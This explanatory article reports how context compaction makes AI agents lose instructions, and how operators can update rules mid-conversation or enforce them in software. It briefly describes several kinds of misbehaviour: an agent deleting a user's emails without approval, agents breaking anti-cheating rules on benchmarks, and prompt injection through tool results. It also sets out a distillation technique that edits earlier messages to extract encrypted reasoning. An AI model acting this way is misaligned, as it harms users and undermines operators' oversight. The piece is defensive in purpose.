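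Violations of these five rules rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose to only 6%. Because of their training, models often follow general safety rules even without an instruction. The bakery's ban on quoting prices is more like a company rule, because without the instruction a model has no reason to withhold them.

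Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably raised the overall rate. In a separate test, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words, but only 23% survived in summaries of up to 15 words.

### Why the loss rarely lowers test scores

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found little sign that compaction makes newer models do worse on long tasks. They gave agents three kinds of work that takes hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models. They varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run on average at the lowest setting and twice at the highest.

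Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction when reproducing papers, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. Its scores for rebuilding programs barely changed.

The programming task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Part of this increase may be because the later summaries come mostly from the two GPT models, which summarised more often and lost more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. Some agents cheated, but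 they began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real Claude Code sessions to see what happens to instructions that users give along the way. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, then checked in a separate step whether the summary still contained them.

| Type of instruction | Missing from the summary |
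|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
| All types | 19% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were lost about six times as often as instructions about what to build. A different judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. Either way, these summaries kept far more than most of those in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the problem may be considerably smaller in a leading product than an average of 17% suggests. But losses can add up over several compactions. If each kept 81% of the remaining instructions, only 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% would be left after five. The real figure could be higher, since an instruction that survived one short summary may be easier to keep in the next.

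Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser focuses on what is needed to continue the task. An agent needs the task description to clean up an inbox, but it can do the job without the instruction to wait for approval. Goals also show up throughout plans, files and progress reports, but an agent that obeys a ban on deleting emails may produce no text about deletion, so the user's one sentence may be the only evidence of the ban.

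This also explains why benchmarks miss the loss. Their goals don't change, no user adds instructions, and the agent's work is saved in files that it can read again. An agent that forgets what it was building can check the files, but it won't find the instruction to stay off the internet there. The score usually measures the finished product, so if the agent breaks that rule, its program may pass just as many tests.

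### Ways to protect an instruction

An obvious remedy is to add a request for constraints to the summary prompt. When Wang and colleagues did this with Anthropic's prompt, the share of constraints kept in the chat texts rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for a Qwen model, but most were still lost. OpenClaw's prompt already had a section for constraints, yet 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment left out the constraint that mattered.

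Keeping constraints outside the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues built a system in which a small model reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction meant to last. The software adds such instructions to a list, and after compaction the assistant receives the summary followed by the list. The list contained 90 to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. This was also higher than the 59% to 71% compliance with the full history, probably because the list came right before the question.

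Extracting constraints from a text of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds, and far less if there were few user messages. The retention score doesn't count instructions that the extractor adds by mistake. The extractor only adds new instructions to the list and never removes old ones, so the bakery's list would contain both "metric units" and "ounces from now on", and the assistant would still have to work out which one applies.

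Chen tested a similar method that repeats each rule word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. Chen tested three of the models further and found that they still completed 99% of permitted requests, so the method hadn't made them overcautious. However, the method needs a stated rule to repeat, so it doesn't cover a preference that a customer has shown but never stated, such as a preference for short answers.

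Keeping recent turns word for word protects the newest instructions, but only until newer turns replace them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version of compaction that allows this. If the bakery kept the last ten turns, each request would be about 10,000 tokens longer, and the customer's request from turn 3 would still survive only if the summary included it. In Chen's tests, keeping only recent text led to violations in 38% of cases, while keeping the beginning as well led to none. But the rule in those tests was in the first turn, so keeping the beginning preserved it.

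Instructions in files survive if the software loads them again. The table shows how Claude Code treats different kinds of instructions, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

| Where the instruction is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | unchanged |
| Main instruction file for the project | loaded again from disk |
| Claude's saved notes | loaded again from disk |
| Rules for particular files or folders | missing until Claude reads a matching file |
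| Skills (sets of instructions for particular tasks) that Claude has used | loaded again, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total |

These files take up space in every request, and someone has to put the instruction in them. Some systems leave this to the model. In Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a warning prompts the model to save important content before compaction (UK AISI's *Compaction*), but the model still has to recognise what is important. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that after the incident with Yue's inbox, OpenClaw edited its own memory file, which survives compaction.

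Salle and colleagues saved the entire conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it, but scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't test whether the file helped agents follow rules, but an agent that no longer knows about a ban has little reason to search an old transcript for it.

The most dependable way to protect the operator's rules is to keep them in a system prompt that stays outside the summary. When Chen put the same rule in different places, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a rule in a user message, 45 for one in a memory entry and 33 for one in a tool result. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message. The memory entry did badly because it was part of the history that the software summarised. In the system prompt, the bakery's ban on prices would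 therefore survive any number of compactions, though it would add a few tokens to each request. The bakery's customers can't write in the system prompt, so their request for ounces needs one of the other methods.

Users can sometimes correct a summary themselves. In a chat service at Dartmouth College, they can check and edit it, according to the college's *Chat Compaction*. This takes time, and they have to remember their earlier instructions well enough to notice what is missing.

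For an action as hard to undo as deleting emails, a check outside the model is safer than any of these methods. The agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment could delete emails without approval. If the software had required the user to confirm each deletion, the emails would have been safe even with the instruction missing from the summary. But software can only enforce rules it can check, and it can't easily tell whether a reply is polite enough.

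## How can an instruction be added, renewed or withdrawn partway through?

Suppose at turn 40 of the wholesale customer's conversation, the bakery decides to let its assistant quote prices. It can edit "never quote prices" in the system prompt, or leave it alone and append a message with the new rule. The model receives the new rule either way, but if the bakery appends a message, the model still receives the old rule too.

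### Editing the top or adding to the end

| | Edit the system prompt | Append a message |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | gone | still at the top, word for word |
| New rule | at the top, about 40,000 tokens before the reply | just before the reply |
| Conversation the server can reuse from the cache | none | everything up to the question at turn 39 |
| Input cost at turn 40 | $0.41 | $0.02 |

With Claude Fable 5.2, editing the system prompt makes the server process and store all 41,200 tokens again. Appending a message instead lets the server read 40,200 tokens from the cache and write only about 1,000.

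Editing an instruction also changes how the earlier conversation reads. If the customer asked for a price at turn 12 and the assistant declined, the edited transcript shows the assistant refusing something its instructions allow. A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, so that refusal could lead to another. If the new instruction is appended instead, the refusal fits the rule in force at the time, and the new message gives the reason the next answer should be different. But the old rule remains in the transcript, and the model has to infer that it no longer applies.

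### Withdrawn rules that still have an effect

A model can go back to obeying a rule that the user has withdrawn, even when it follows current rules well. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) calls this relapse. In a pilot designed to put models under stress, relapse rates ranged from 10% to 65%, while models almost never broke rules that were still in force. Relapse rates may be much lower in ordinary conversations. The transcripts in the pilot contained both the withdrawn rules and earlier answers that followed them.

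A model may keep obeying a withdrawn rule even when it can identify that the rule has ended. *StateWise* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out the current rules at each turn, including a marker for each rule that the user had withdrawn. On conversations like those in its training, the model got this list right 92% of the time. Yet it obeyed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as the original model. Even training on single messages with several constraints made the model return to withdrawn rules more often. The training apparently made the model more likely to obey any constraint in the text, whether or not it still applied.

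*When Instructions Change* (2026) is more favorable to such lists. It argues that models need training to keep track of which instructions are in force, and it distinguishes four ways an instruction can change. The bakery's customer could override the request for metric units by asking for ounces, revoke the request for ounces, make an exception for the yeast, or ask for ounces only until the dough is finished.

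If the customer says "forget what I said about ounces", the earlier request for metric units might apply again, or the customer might no longer care. For its test scenarios, *When Context Changes* (2026) uses a strict rule that a withdrawal cancels the update it names and the changes that update made, but nothing else. Under that rule, the metric request would apply again. A customer who wants grams can avoid the ambiguity by asking for grams. For the same reason, the bakery's message at turn 40 should state both that the ban has ended and what to do about prices from now on.

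### System messages in the middle of a conversation

If the bakery appends a message with the user role, the model will treat it as coming from the customer, who has no authority to lift the bakery's ban. Since Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic has let developers put system messages among the other messages, so they can update a model's instructions without losing the cache or pretending to be the user. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Improved Coding and New Effort Controls* (2026) dates that release to 28 May.

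According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a system message added mid-conversation has the operator's authority and takes precedence over the original system prompt from that point on. It can't be the first message, and it normally has to come straight after a user message, which may contain tool results, and straight before Claude's reply. The server rejects a system message placed between Claude's request for a tool and the result. At turn 40, the bakery would put its message after the customer's question, so the new rule would come immediately before Claude's answer.

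If the bakery changes its mind again at turn 45, it should append another system message and leave the earlier one in place, because deleting the earlier one would invalidate the cache from that message onward. A system message can also withdraw or add a tool, so the bakery could stop offering the stock lookup partway through without changing the list of tools at the start.

Claude doesn't obey every instruction given in this role. Anthropic trains it to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even if they come from the operator, so the company advises developers to state what has changed and let Claude act on it. For example, "Wholesale customers may now see prices" should work better than "ignore what the customer said earlier".

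Anthropic is testing turn-scoped system messages for instructions that only matter for the next reply. The server removes these messages from the text the model receives once another user message follows. Tool results count as a user message, so during a long task the software has to add the instruction again after each round of results to keep it in effect. The old copies stay in the client's message list, but Anthropic doesn't charge for them.

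Turn-scoped messages make frequent reminders practical. If the bakery repeated its whole 2,000-token system prompt on each of 50 turns and kept every copy, the copies would add 100,000 tokens. With turn-scoped messages, the model would receive only one copy at a time. After a reminder disappears, the server has to reprocess the reply that followed it, because the reply's keys and values depended on the reminder. This adds little work in the bakery's conversation, since the server processes each reply as new input on the next turn anyway.

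### Late instructions and planted ones

Two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, may treat a system message right after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it, according to Anthropic. This happens because they were trained to resist prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model will read. Planted instructions usually reach a model through tool results, so these models have learned to distrust text that comes just after a tool result as well.

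On most Claude models that accept system messages partway through a conversation, if someone types a message while the model is still working, the software can pass it on as a system message after the next tool result. Claude can then take it into account without starting over. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic tells developers to put the person's words in the user message that contains the tool result, as separate text after the result. The software's own reminders should still go in a system message after that user message. Anthropic gives no figures for how often these two models ignore a system message.

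A genuine late instruction and a planted one can look the same. "The shop's policy has changed, and you may now quote prices" could come from the bakery or from someone who has tampered with its stock database. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse planted instructions even if they appear "authoritative or urgent", but a real change of policy is often both. The role label is the clearest difference, since the bakery's software assigns it and the author of a web page normally can't set it.

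A model that relied only on a message's label would follow every late instruction from the bakery, but also any planted text that the bakery's software put in a system message by mistake. Anthropic warns developers never to put web pages or tool output in system messages, because Claude would treat the content as the operator's instructions. A model that also considers a message's position and wording is safer against such mistakes but sometimes ignores its operator's real instructions.

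Which error is worse depends on the instruction. The customer gets a long answer if the assistant ignores a reminder about length, but the bakery loses money if it obeys a planted instruction to send a payment. Developers can make the choice easier for the model by keeping their own instructions separate from text written by outsiders. Anthropic advises them not to put their instructions in tool results, where Claude may ignore them or report them as an attack, and to enclose outsiders' text in a data format whose boundaries the text can't break.

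### Why earlier messages are harder to edit now

On recent Claude models, editing the system prompt at turn 40 could invalidate Claude's earlier reasoning as well as the bakery's cache. Claude returns its reasoning to the client in encrypted blocks, and the client sends them back with the rest of the conversation. Under a 2026 rule called preserved thinking, a block is valid only if everything before it, including the tools, the system prompt and all earlier messages, stays the same.

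According to Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies to all developer accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to do anything.

The bakery uses Fable 5.2, so changing one word of its system prompt at turn 40 would invalidate the reasoning from all 39 earlier turns. By default, the server would reject the request with an error. The bakery could instead have the server drop the invalid reasoning, and Claude would answer from the visible messages alone. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may then write far more tokens.

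Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. The company encrypts Claude's reasoning partly because it is especially useful for distillation. But a user could change the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents. Anthropic says this technique is common in large distillation campaigns, some of which use thousands of fake accounts. It acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages.

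The client still keeps the transcript and can invent or alter visible messages if it gives up the reasoning that follows them, so preserved thinking can't prove that a transcript is genuine. The client also has to give up reasoning when it makes useful edits, such as replacing Claude's old replies with placeholders or summarising old turns. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* tells developers to "only add to a conversation". If they have to remove a password or planted text from the history, they should also remove all the reasoning after the first place it appears.

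Removing messages from the end, however, leaves everything before the remaining reasoning unchanged, so a user can go back to turn 39 and continue from there without invalidating the earlier blocks.

Adding a new message to a conversation keeps Claude's earlier reasoning, but that reasoning may include conclusions based on the old rule. If Claude concluded at turn 12 that it must not mention prices, that conclusion is still in the text at turn 40. None of the relapse studies described above tested whether keeping such conclusions in the text makes a withdrawn rule harder to give up.

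### How much reminders help

Renewing an instruction is simpler than withdrawing one because the old and new text agree. In their persona study, Leins and colleagues had a model play a student with ADHD symptoms and compared five kinds of reminder with no reminder, using 200 conversations for each. The software added each reminder to the text for one reply and then removed it, much like a turn-scoped system message.

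The researchers tested two reminders. One was a two-sentence request to remember the persona in the system prompt, and the other repeated the whole persona prompt. They sent each reminder either after messages 8, 16 and 24 or when the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In the fifth version, which also used the score trigger, another model compared the current symptoms with the original ones and wrote a short instruction to correct the difference. The table shows the results. Starting scores were between 26.2 and 27.5 out of 54.

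| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | Final score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | triggered | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona prompt | fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona prompt | triggered | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | triggered | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

The trigger had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule, although it sent more reminders. Leins and colleagues suggest that it reacts too late, because it sends a reminder only after the persona has faded. Repeating the whole prompt worked somewhat better than asking the model to remember it. For the student with moderate symptoms, the two-sentence reminder had no statistically significant effect.

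The tailored instruction did much better, but the comparison was biased in its favour. The model that wrote it was given the judges' latest ratings and the same 18 questionnaire items they used for the final score, so it could ask for exactly the symptoms that would raise the score, whether or not the student became more convincing overall. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory. Still, telling a model what it is getting wrong is sensible, and the bakery could do the same with "your last three replies were over 50 words".

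The reminders wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average between ratings when a reminder containing the whole prompt came between them, and fell by 5.2 points when none did. The second figure includes the steep drop at the start of each conversation, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The software deleted each reminder after one reply, and the study didn't test whether a permanent copy would have worked for longer. Five reminders helped only slightly more than three, though those conversations came from separate runs.

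Dongre and colleagues also found that reminders had a short-lived effect on their simulated shop and airline customers. Divergence from the reference model dropped right after most reminders, then rose again in some cases. An AI judge rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal. Two reminders raised the average rating from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5, depending on the model, which was proportionally larger than the 6 to 12% fall in divergence.

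The paper also gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeds a word limit twice and returns to it after a reminder. The example is probably an illustration rather than real output, because one of the model's bullet points about photosynthesis describes the effect of the reminder.

### Starting again with a better brief

Users can't write system messages, and in many apps they can't edit the transcript, but they can start a new chat. This removes both the withdrawn instruction and the old replies that followed it, unless a memory feature brings the instruction back.

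Anthropic advises Claude Code users who have corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue to clear the conversation and write a more specific request that includes what they have learned. The company says this "almost always" works better than continuing a long session full of corrections. It offers no measurements, but the advice fits the finding that models do much better when they get a task in one message than when they get it in pieces.

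Suppose the bakery's customer has spent ten turns on a rye recipe, changed from grams to ounces, and twice corrected the number of loaves. The customer could start a new chat with "rye bread for 30 people, in ounces, no seeds", and the model would have no grams or wrong quantities to copy. But the customer has to remember to include "no seeds", because anything missing from the brief is lost, as it would be with a poor summary.

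For larger tasks, Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user and write a full specification, which becomes the first message of a new session. An agent can also recover much of its progress from files. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that recent Claude models do this well enough that starting fresh is sometimes better than compaction. But rereading the files takes time and tokens. Anthropic suggests starting a new session for each new task and staying in the old one if a related task still needs its context.

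Going back to an earlier message is a smaller step. In Claude Code, users can reword any of their previous messages, and the software drops everything after it. A customer who got a bad answer at turn 39 could rewrite that question and keep the first 38 turns.

### Rules that software enforces

All of these methods change what the model reads, but the model may still not comply. When software enforces a rule, the model can request an action, but the software carries it out only if the rule allows it.

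Anthropic calls a project's written instructions in Claude Code "advisory" and recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point in Claude's work, for example to block changes to a particular folder. Anthropic says hooks ensure that certain actions happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A hook works just as well after 50 turns or a bad summary of the conversation, and the user can remove it without leaving an old rule in the transcript. However, if a hook stops Claude from finishing until a test passes, Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row.

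Anthropic provides system prompt text that instructs Claude never to send money itself. But it warns that this text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", so, as a control, a person should approve every request to a tool that can move money. If an agent should never pay anyone, it can have a tool that prepares payments for a person to release, and no tool that sends them.

The bakery could protect its prices in a similar way. Its stock lookup returns "rye loaf, 6 left, £4.20", and the software could remove the price before passing the result to the model. The model might still make up a price, but it couldn't reveal the real one. A filter that searches finished replies for a pound sign and a number would catch "£4.20" but miss "a little over four pounds".

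Human approval also has a weakness. Claude Code asks permission by default before it changes files or runs commands, but Anthropic says that by the tenth request, people are "just clicking through". Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which another model reviews commands and blocks those that look risky. This mode interrupts users less, but its protection again depends on a model's judgement. Users can also approve harmless commands in advance, or restrict which files and networks Claude can reach.

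Software can also ask for approval less often. For an inbox like Yue's, it could let the agent read and sort emails freely and ask only before deleting any. A single request listing all the emails to be deleted would be easier to check than hundreds of separate requests.
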